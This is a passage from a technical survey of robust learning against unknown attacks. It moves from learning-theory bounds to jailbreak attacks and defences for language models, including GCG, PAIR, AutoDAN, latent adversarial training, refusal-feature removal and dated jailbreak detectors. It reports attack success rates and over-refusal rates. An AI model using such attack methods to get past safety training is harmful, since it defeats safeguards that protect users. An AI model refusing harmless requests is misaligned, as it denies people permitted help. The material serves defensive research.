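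The guarantee against a real attacker follows from the guessing game. Every successful attack is an input that the model labelled wrongly, and the best learner makes at most m mistakes however the opponent chooses the inputs. The attacker can therefore succeed at most m times, even by changing method or adapting to each update. The guarantee doesn't limit when these successes happen, so the last one could come years after deployment.

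With a perfect oracle, the main algorithm, CycleRobust, runs the same game before deployment. It queries the oracle about each training example in turn. If the oracle returns a change that fools the model, the learner updates the model on the altered input with its original label. The algorithm stops after a full pass without a successful attack. With m = 3 and 1,000 examples, at most three passes can contain a successful attack, so the algorithm stops within four passes and 4,000 queries.

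The final model also works on new examples, because it depends on at most m of the training examples, those on which an attack succeeded. Leaving out any of the others would have produced the same model. They therefore act like a test set on which the model turned out to be robust. For n training examples, Montasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R_S(\hat f)\le\frac{2}{n-2m}\Big(m\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

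For the eight thresholds, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the robust error is at most 1.4%.

An imperfect attack procedure can't certify that a model is robust, so the learner waits until a model survives a long run of attacks. If m = 3, training produces at most four models. A model that the procedure fools more than 1% of the time has at most about a 1.2% chance of surviving 440 attacks in a row, so the chance that any of the four passes this test by luck is below 5%. This bound applies only to the procedure used in training, and a better search of the same perturbation set may still fool the model often.

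### How many attacks are necessary

Montasser and colleagues prove their lower bound with a longer version of the example above. A million points lie in a row, with the leftmost labelled + and the rightmost labelled −. The points between them are altered versions of the left end up to some position hidden from the learner, and altered versions of the right end after it. Only a threshold at exactly that position is robust, and any other has a robust error of at least 50%. If the oracle gives as little information as possible, the learner must make about 10 queries. The Littlestone dimension limits the number of successful attacks to 19.

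In general, N thresholds require about half of log₂N queries, even if the learner knows the data distribution. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite number of queries is enough, so thresholds on a line are not learnable when the perturbation set is completely unknown, even with a perfect oracle and unlimited clean data. A class is robustly learnable with the oracle exactly when m is finite, which is a much stricter condition than a finite d.

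For classes other than thresholds, the proved minimum can be much lower, around log log m queries. Montasser and colleagues left open whether m itself is the right measure.

A second algorithm by Montasser and colleagues needs a number of training examples that depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d*, not on the Littlestone dimension. The dual VC dimension is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and models swapped. For linear models d* equals d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. The algorithm's number of queries is m multiplied by a factor exponential in d and d*. Montasser's 2026 result reduces that factor to a polynomial in d and d*.

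If no model in the class is perfectly robust, the guarantees are much weaker. Of the two 2021 algorithms for this case, the one that needs fewer queries guarantees only a robust error of at most twice the lowest in the class, plus ε. If the best model has a robust error of 30%, that bound is 60% plus ε, which is worse than always predicting the more common label. The other algorithm's robust error is within ε of the best model's, but its query bound grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

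### When the defender knows the candidates

A defender often knows something about the likely changes, for example that they are small in some norm. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (2023), Lechner, Pathak and Urner studied learners that are given a class of candidate sets that includes the true one.

The easiest case is a totally ordered class of perturbation sets, in which any two candidates can be ranked. One candidate counts as smaller than another if, for every model in the model class, the larger one can change the model's answer on every input where the smaller one can. The ℓ2 balls of all budgets form such a class, since each ball contains all the smaller ones.

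In the realisable case, clean training data are then enough for every class with finite d. The learner finds the largest candidate for which some model is robust on all the training examples. The true set passes this test, so the chosen candidate is at least as large, and robustness to it includes robustness to the true set. If the defender writes the budget as an 8-bit number, a binary search needs about eight rounds of robust training.

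The guarantee proved by Lechner and colleagues requires a number of examples proportional to d·2^d/ε. They adapted an older proof for known perturbation sets. The 2026 voting methods have since removed the exponential factor for known sets, so the same improvement is probably possible for unknown sets.

This strategy fails if no model is perfectly robust. Suppose that, in the example above, input 0 (label +) makes up a quarter of the data and input 1 (label −) makes up the rest. Only input 0 can move to 0.5 under the smaller candidate set, but both inputs can under the larger one.

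| Answer at 0.5 | Robust error, smaller candidate | Robust error, larger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| + | 0% | 75% |
| − | 25% | 25% |

The right choice depends on which candidate perturbation set is true, and the learner can't tell that from clean data. Lechner and colleagues show that a learner with a perfect oracle can solve this problem. The learner lists the subsets of the training data on which some model is robust to some candidate, and orders them by the largest candidate for which this holds. It then uses the oracle in a binary search to find where the true set falls in this order. There are at most 2ⁿ subsets of n examples, so the search takes about n steps, with at most n queries each. Finally, the learner trains on the largest subset that allows robustness to the true set.

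The results extend to a finite union of chains, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of every budget. The learner trains one model for each chain. In the realisable case, the model for the chain with the true set has low robust error, but all the models may do equally well on clean data, so the learner uses the oracle to compare them. A set of k models has Littlestone dimension at most log₂k, however large it was for the original class. Any class with finite d is therefore learnable, including thresholds on a line.

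The eight ImageNet-UA attacks with unknown budgets would form roughly a union of eight chains, so the Littlestone dimension would be at most 3 in this final step. But the guarantee would not cover a ninth kind of change. Without an oracle, even two chains are too many, as candidates A and B show.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) studies tolerant learning, in which a model must withstand changes up to one budget but only has to do as well as the best model does under a slightly larger budget. This makes the exact budget less important but doesn't help with a new type of change.

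### When abstention is required

Some classes of candidate perturbation sets are too rich for a learner to succeed, even with a perfect oracle. Lechner and colleagues give an example with threshold classifiers, in which −3 has label + and 3 has label −. Each input can move an unknown distance, and the two distances are unrelated. If the two ranges fill the gap between the inputs without overlapping, only a threshold exactly where they meet is robust. A finite number of queries can't identify an arbitrary real number, so the learner may end up with a robust error of 50%.

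A model that may abstain avoids this problem without any queries. Lechner and colleagues count an error if the model abstains or answers wrongly on an unaltered input, or if it answers wrongly on any altered version. Abstaining on an altered version does not count as an error. The learner trains one model as if only −3 could move, which answers + almost all the way to 3. It trains another as if only 3 could move, which answers − almost all the way to −3. The combined model answers only where the two agree, so it abstains across the whole gap.

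In the realisable case, the same method works for any finite union of chains if d is finite. The models for the chains are all accurate on clean inputs, so they rarely disagree there. On altered inputs, the model for the right chain is nearly always correct, so an answer that all the models share is nearly always correct too.

For some model classes, a learner that can abstain has a guarantee against every possible perturbation set, without needing a list of candidate sets. The learner compares all the models that fit the training data and answers only if they agree. The guarantee requires a finite disagreement coefficient, which limits how large the region of disagreement can be among models close to the best one. For thresholds, the coefficient is at most 2. If each threshold differs from the best one on at most 1% of inputs, they can disagree only on the 1% of inputs nearest the best threshold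 on either side, or 2% in total. Large neural networks can probably fit the same training images in so many ways that some pair would disagree on almost any new image, so the learner would abstain nearly all the time.

### Arbitrary inserted inputs

Since 2023, theorists have also studied abstention in a setting without a perturbation set. Over T rounds, the learner receives random clean inputs mixed with any number of inputs that the attacker made up, and it can answer or abstain on each one. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstaining counts only on clean inputs.

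The strongest results so far come from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can measure the uncertainty left in the set V of models that fit the labels so far:

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V)$$

where ρ_k(V) is the probability that the models in V can label k random clean inputs in every possible way, and β is a setting. For each new input, the learner calculates how much uncertainty either label would leave. It abstains if both would leave a lot, and otherwise gives the label that would leave more. A mistake then reduces Θ to at most three quarters of its value. Since Θ starts below (1+β)^d and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

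$$\frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. For thresholds and a million rounds, setting β to a million guarantees at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on clean inputs. These bounds do not depend on the Littlestone dimension, even though the attacker may insert any input.

Not knowing the clean distribution makes the problem much harder, because the learner can't tell which past inputs were clean. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows that the total number of errors must then grow at least in proportion to √T for some classes with d = 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class with finite d; its errors grow roughly as T^(3/4). In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues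 gave a method whose errors grow as √(dT) and proved that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

These results for an unknown distribution assume that the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Comparable guarantees against an attacker who reacts to the learner cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear models. Yu and Blanchard pose the general case as an open question.

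### How far real attacks fall short of a perfect oracle

A failed PGD search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. DINOv2's scores under PGD, for example, were misleading. Montasser and colleagues point out that a perfect oracle, which would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, is generally intractable, even for simple perturbation sets.

Whoever builds an oracle must also program the perturbation set into it. The set is then unknown to the training algorithm but known to the defender, and an oracle can't cover a kind of change that nobody has thought of. A defender who has an oracle for each of several sets can call them in turn to get an oracle for the union.

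A further problem is that PGD gets no useful gradient from the artificial models that the more data-efficient of the 2021 algorithms submits to the oracle. The algorithm builds these models to make the oracle return altered inputs that it hasn't returned before. Their outputs change in jumps because they compare patterns of answers from many other models.

The bounds are also too large to be useful for neural networks. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(320 million) possible settings, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 320 million. The guarantee for a deployed model applies in principle, but on this estimate it would allow 320 million successful attacks. The true dimension may be far smaller, but the best learner in the guessing game would still have to track an impossibly large number of models. The guarantee also assumes that some setting of the weights is perfectly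 robust, and even the best models on ImageNet-UA are far from perfectly robust.

Adversarial training resembles CycleRobust, since both update a model on successful attacks. But one gradient step doesn't guarantee a limit on how many mistakes the model makes. Montasser and colleagues knew of no proof in 2021 that adversarial training generalises even to new attacks from the same set. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among networks, each adversarially trained on a random half of the data, would be more robust on new examples.

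## How does the problem change for language models?

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from a picture and changes it, so a defender can measure how far the altered picture is from the original. Attacks on language models often have no such original. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway, though it may share no wording with the same request stated directly.

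### Why text has no natural perturbation set

The simplest distance between two texts counts the words that differ. A limit on this distance allows changes that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as adding "not", and forbids many that preserve it, such as a translation, which changes nearly every word. A neural network could compute a better distance, but researchers have not agreed on one, and attackers could probably distort it, as they can with LPIPS for images.

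Jailbreaks also don't work by making small changes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows earlier work in dividing them into two types. Some set a model's safety training against its other objectives, such as following instructions. Others put the request in a form, such as an encoding, that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that safety training hardly covered.

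Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, drop the requirement that an altered prompt keep its meaning. They treat prompts as triggers and judge only the answer. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer y contains harmful content and 0 otherwise. A model f is then fully robust if

$$h(f(x))=0\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

This resembles the contest for telling birds from bicycles, in which attackers could submit any image. However, a model that refuses every request meets this condition, so a defence must also be scored on its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. This rate serves the same purpose as clean accuracy for images.

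Searching for attacks is also harder because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker can't move a token a small step along a gradient. One common attack, GCG, uses gradients to suggest token replacements and then tries many of them. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that R2D2, a defence that trains against GCG, needs 2,566 forward passes through the model where ordinary refusal training needs one.

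### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids both problems by changing the model's internal activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into early layers f, which turn an input into activations, and later layers g, which turn activations into an output. Training then minimises

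$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation set defined over the network's activations instead of its inputs. Activations are continuous, unlike tokens, so projected gradient descent works again. Casper and colleagues don't expect real attackers to edit activations. They hope that when an unforeseen input causes a failure, it does so through internal states that the search can reach directly.

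A ball of activations is a rough substitute for a set of prompts. It contains states that no prompt produces, and some jailbreaks may produce states outside it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret or choose on principle, and that the results depend on which layer they attack.

Their clearest success was on images. They tested a ResNet-50 on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues, none used in training, and measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage on unseen human-written attacks was only 1.1%. They also trained a chat model but did not test it on jailbreaks.

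Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test jailbreaks, using a targeted version of LAT. For each harmful request, the search looks for a change in activations that makes a particular harmful answer more likely:

$$\min_{\delta}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

where ỹ is the harmful answer. The model then learns to refuse despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once and combined this with attacks on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

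| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

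The training used none of these attacks. It took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much in the same study's tests on Llama-2. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

A later attack broke the defence almost completely. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to produce natural-sounding prompts that fit a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues found that it succeeded on 94% of harmful requests against a Llama-3 model trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT method, compared with 98% against the original model. The same LAT model had held GCG to 9% and PAIR to 15%, so good results on several older attacks did not predict this failure. The new attack also succeeded on 77% to 92% of requests against three other defences.

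Hu and colleagues' defence trains on prompts from such a generator and also attacks the prompts' embeddings. It reduced the new attack's success rate to 32%, but the attack no longer counts as unseen because the model was trained on it. Training on the generated prompts without attacking the embeddings reduced the rate to 23%, but left the model open to an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, which succeeded on 88% of requests. Hu and colleagues also set the budget for changes to the embeddings to infinity and limited only the number of search steps, so the perturbation set has no boundary and its effective size depends on the search procedure.

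### Removing the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues replace the search over activations with one fixed change. At each layer, they calculate the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h]$$

This difference is called the refusal feature, because earlier work found that models rely on it to decide whether to refuse. With r̂ as r rescaled to length 1, training removes the feature from a harmful request's activations and teaches the model to refuse anyway:

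$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

The perturbation set for each harmful request has two members, the normal activations and those without the feature. The feature changes as the model learns, so the trainer recalculates it every four steps. The method needs no gradient search and only about 50% more forward passes than refusal training.

The argument for such a small set is that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of attack on three models and found that all four shifted activations in roughly the direction that removes the refusal feature. When they restored the feature to the value it usually has on harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. The restoration test is the stronger evidence because it shows the attacks depend on weakening the feature.

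The table gives attack success rates for two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Refusal-feature training used only the attack in the last column, which removes the refusal feature directly.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Human-written templates | Feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
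| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal feature | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal feature | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |

The method works about as well as training that needs much more compute. On Mistral, it defends against GCG attacks better than R2D2 does, even though R2D2 uses GCG attacks in training. But more than a quarter of AutoDAN attacks on Mistral still succeed.

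Yu and colleagues also describe removing the refusal feature as close to the worst possible change in activations. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared the feature with 99 random directions of the same length. Random directions are a weak comparison, just as random noise is a weak attack on an image classifier. A gradient search might find a much more damaging change.

The GCG attacks that still succeeded often led the model to answer in another language or in an informal dialect of English, far from the requests that Yu and colleagues had used to calculate the feature. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports a related problem, also seen with images, in which training against one attack can weaken a model against another. On a toy task where a model must never produce the word "purple", the model Vicuna avoided the French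 equivalent on 99.6% of French prompts after ordinary safety training, but on only 24.6% after adversarial training on one kind of attack.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found evidence against a single mechanism shared by all jailbreaks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which attacks would succeed. On familiar kinds of attack, the probes were at least 70% accurate on all five models tested. When one kind of attack was left out of training, mean accuracy on that kind was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model transferred well.

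Both findings could be right if all jailbreaks weaken the refusal feature, but through different properties of the prompt. In that case, training a model to refuse without the feature would help against many attacks, while a detector trained on one kind of jailbreak would still miss others.

### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, search for a wide range of activation changes without using any jailbreak prompts. They start from the activations h of a harmful request that the model refuses and add a direction v with a fixed strength R:

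$$h_{\text{adv}}=h+Rv$$

One method finds useful directions by searching for changes in an early layer that cause large and consistent shifts in a later one, while penalising directions that resemble each other. On Mistral-7B, an average of 267 out of 512 directions turned the model's refusal of a given request into a harmful answer.

The defence leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its activations during use. A small network f gives each activation a score, which should be high for states that lead to refusal. The defence moves activations uphill in several steps:

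$$h^{(k+1)}=h^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

where η is the step size. Training alternates between finding simulated jailbreaks where the slope of f is too shallow to correct them and making f steeper there. It also keeps f almost flat around harmless requests, so that the defence barely changes them.

Chen and colleagues first show why a defence might need simulated attacks. AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method, learns from examples of jailbreaks. After training on GCG alone, it had a harmfulness score of 38.5 out of 100 when attacked with PAIR. Adding two more kinds of attack to its training, neither of them PAIR, reduced the score only to 35.7, but training on all six kinds in the test, including PAIR, reduced it to 7.8.

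The next table compares defences on Mistral-7B. The harmfulness score is the average over the six kinds of attack, and the AlphaSteer row is for the version trained on all six. Circuit breakers train a model to produce meaningless activations when it starts to give a harmful answer.

| Defence | Harmfulness score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 1.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3% |
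| LAT | 6.7 | 32.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 5.9 | 25.6% |
| Simulated jailbreaks | 5.3 | 20.7% |

Matching AlphaSteer without any jailbreak examples is a real advance. But the defended model refuses far more harmless questions that sound risky, about one in five, up from one in 59. Training also used 500 questions from the benchmark that measures over-refusal, so the refusal rate could be higher on unfamiliar questions.

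Attackers who know about the defence do better. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG against the defended Mistral model, the harmfulness score rose from 7.1 to 12.6, and to 15.5 when the attack also searched for states that the defence corrects only weakly. Both scores are far below the original model's 63.3, but the test covered only one attack method.

All six kinds of attack in the test date from 2022 and 2023, years before the defence. The training data contained none of them, but the researchers knew about them when they designed the method. Hu and colleagues' results for LAT show how much a newer attack can change a defence's measured robustness.

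### Attacks as combinations of skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe the family of attacks by what attackers do rather than by what happens inside the model. They hypothesise that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. For example, role-play and disguising the wording of a request could each count as a skill, and one prompt can use both.

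They analysed 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated process extracts the skills from these attacks and compresses them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, or primitives, and language models write a readable description of each. Sparse dictionary learning, the general technique, represents each item as a list of numbers s and approximates it with a few entries d_k from the dictionary:

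$$s\approx\sum_k a_k d_k,\qquad\text{with most }a_k=0$$

If two extracted skills are nearly the same, one dictionary entry can represent both. A new attack counts as a recombination if a few existing entries reconstruct its skills well. Dabas and colleagues found that entries from earlier attacks could explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

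Some of that improvement may be automatic. If the measure is the error of the best reconstruction, adding entries to a dictionary can't increase it, because the old entries are still available. A useful comparison would be how well the same dictionary reconstructs ordinary prompts. The level of detail also matters, because a term as broad as "role-play" can describe many attacks that affect a model in quite different ways.

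The defence, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), tests the hypothesis more practically by training a model on varied combinations of primitives instead of on individual published attacks. Just 20 primitives make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, far more than the number of published methods. Combinations are also worth training on because an attack that mixes two familiar changes can lie outside both original sets, as Tramèr and Boneh showed for images.

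Dabas and colleagues report that ASCoT substantially improves robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn jailbreaks, while keeping over-refusal low. Covering more skills mattered more than adding training data. This fits AlphaSteer's results, where examples of a few kinds of attack gave little protection against the rest. Defenders can therefore focus on collecting new attacks that the dictionary reconstructs badly, since these are the most useful for training.

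### Testing on attacks that came later

Dabas and colleagues use later attacks as a stand-in for unseen ones. The fixed list in ImageNet-UA comes mostly from one research team, whereas later jailbreaks come from many people trying to get past current models. Splitting attacks by date therefore makes the test attacks more like those a deployed defence will face. Designers also can't tune a defence to the test if they finish the defence before the attacks appear.

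Researchers more often split the attacks by date afterwards, when they already know the later ones. They can then adjust a method until it does well on those attacks, just as they can with a fixed list. Training the language model after an attack became public can also spoil the test, because the model may have learned to refuse that attack before the defence was added. The cutoff date should therefore apply to the model as well as to the defence.

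Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a test set of dated prompts for detectors, which flag suspicious prompts before the model answers. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks use templates from a public website. The researchers combined these templates with different harmful requests and sampled them according to how popular each template was at the time.

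A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The later figure probably understates how often it missed new jailbreaks, because popular early ones could keep appearing in the later samples. Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions worked as well as using human labels. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained.

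The results were very different for attacks unlike anything in the data. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and counted only prompts that had produced harmful answers. The weekly retrained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts.

A second system did much better because it tests what a prompt does. It separates the reusable part of a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, combines that part with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers them. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks.

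Even a split by date tests only the attacks that people happened to invent. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were not trying to get past the detectors in the study, and Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detectors. A deployed defence would influence which attacks people invent next.

### Do new attacks really reuse old skills?

The human-written jailbreaks of 2023 suggest that attacks change gradually, since a detector could keep up with them using only its own labels. GCG and AutoDAN are evidence against relying on gradual change, because their automated jailbreaks were almost entirely new to a detector trained only on human-written ones. A dictionary built from the same human-written prompts might have had no useful entry for a string of apparently meaningless tokens.

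Published attacks are also a biased sample. Researchers read each other's papers, build on known methods and often test them on the same models, so published attacks would look like recombinations of earlier ones even if private attacks were more varied. People who find a valuable jailbreak may keep it secret, and automated searches can find methods that no person would think of. Dabas and colleagues' evidence supports the view that attacks in two years of research papers were mostly recombinations, but it is weaker evidence of what attackers who don't publish will do.

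A stronger test would freeze the dictionary and the defence, then collect attacks from people paid to break that defence who don't have to publish their methods. The most informative result would be whether the attacks the dictionary reconstructs badly are also the ones that succeed.

### What a guarantee for text could mean

A proof of robustness could cover every change, up to a given size, to the activations that a harmful request produces. It would then apply to any prompt whose activations fall within that distance of the original ones. But nobody can list those prompts, and a translation of the request might not be among them.

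Hu and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, which concerns averages over natural language. Their generator produces prompts that fit a given harmful answer. Suppose its distribution differs from the true one by at most ε on average, measured by total variation distance, and the size of the loss never exceeds M. The average worst-case losses under the true distribution and the generator's then satisfy

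$$|R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{generator}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two can differ by at most 0.2. But nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, so nobody can measure ε. The training loss Hu and colleagues use also has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. And an average over natural prompts is weak evidence of how a model will handle an attacker who picks a rare one.

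A dictionary of skills would allow a statistical guarantee. Suppose a dictionary has 100 primitives, which make 161,700 combinations of three. If a model refuses harmful requests under all 300 combinations drawn at random, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the combinations succeed. But up to about 1,600 combinations could still succeed, and an attacker needs only one. Each combination can also be worded in countless ways, and the guarantee would cover only the wordings that the tester's method tends to produce.

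The learning theory of abstention fits language models best, because some of its guarantees hold even if an attacker can insert any input. A refusal is a form of abstention, so a similar guarantee for a chat model would limit both how many harmful answers it gives, whatever the prompts, and how many ordinary requests it refuses. This would not require a measure of distance between texts. However, the existing theorems assume that some model in a sufficiently simple class gives every correct answer, and that the learner sees the correct label after each round. For a chat model, this would require reliable judgments of whether each answer was harmful, and researchers have only imperfect judges. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic judge counted as successful attacks may have been false positives.
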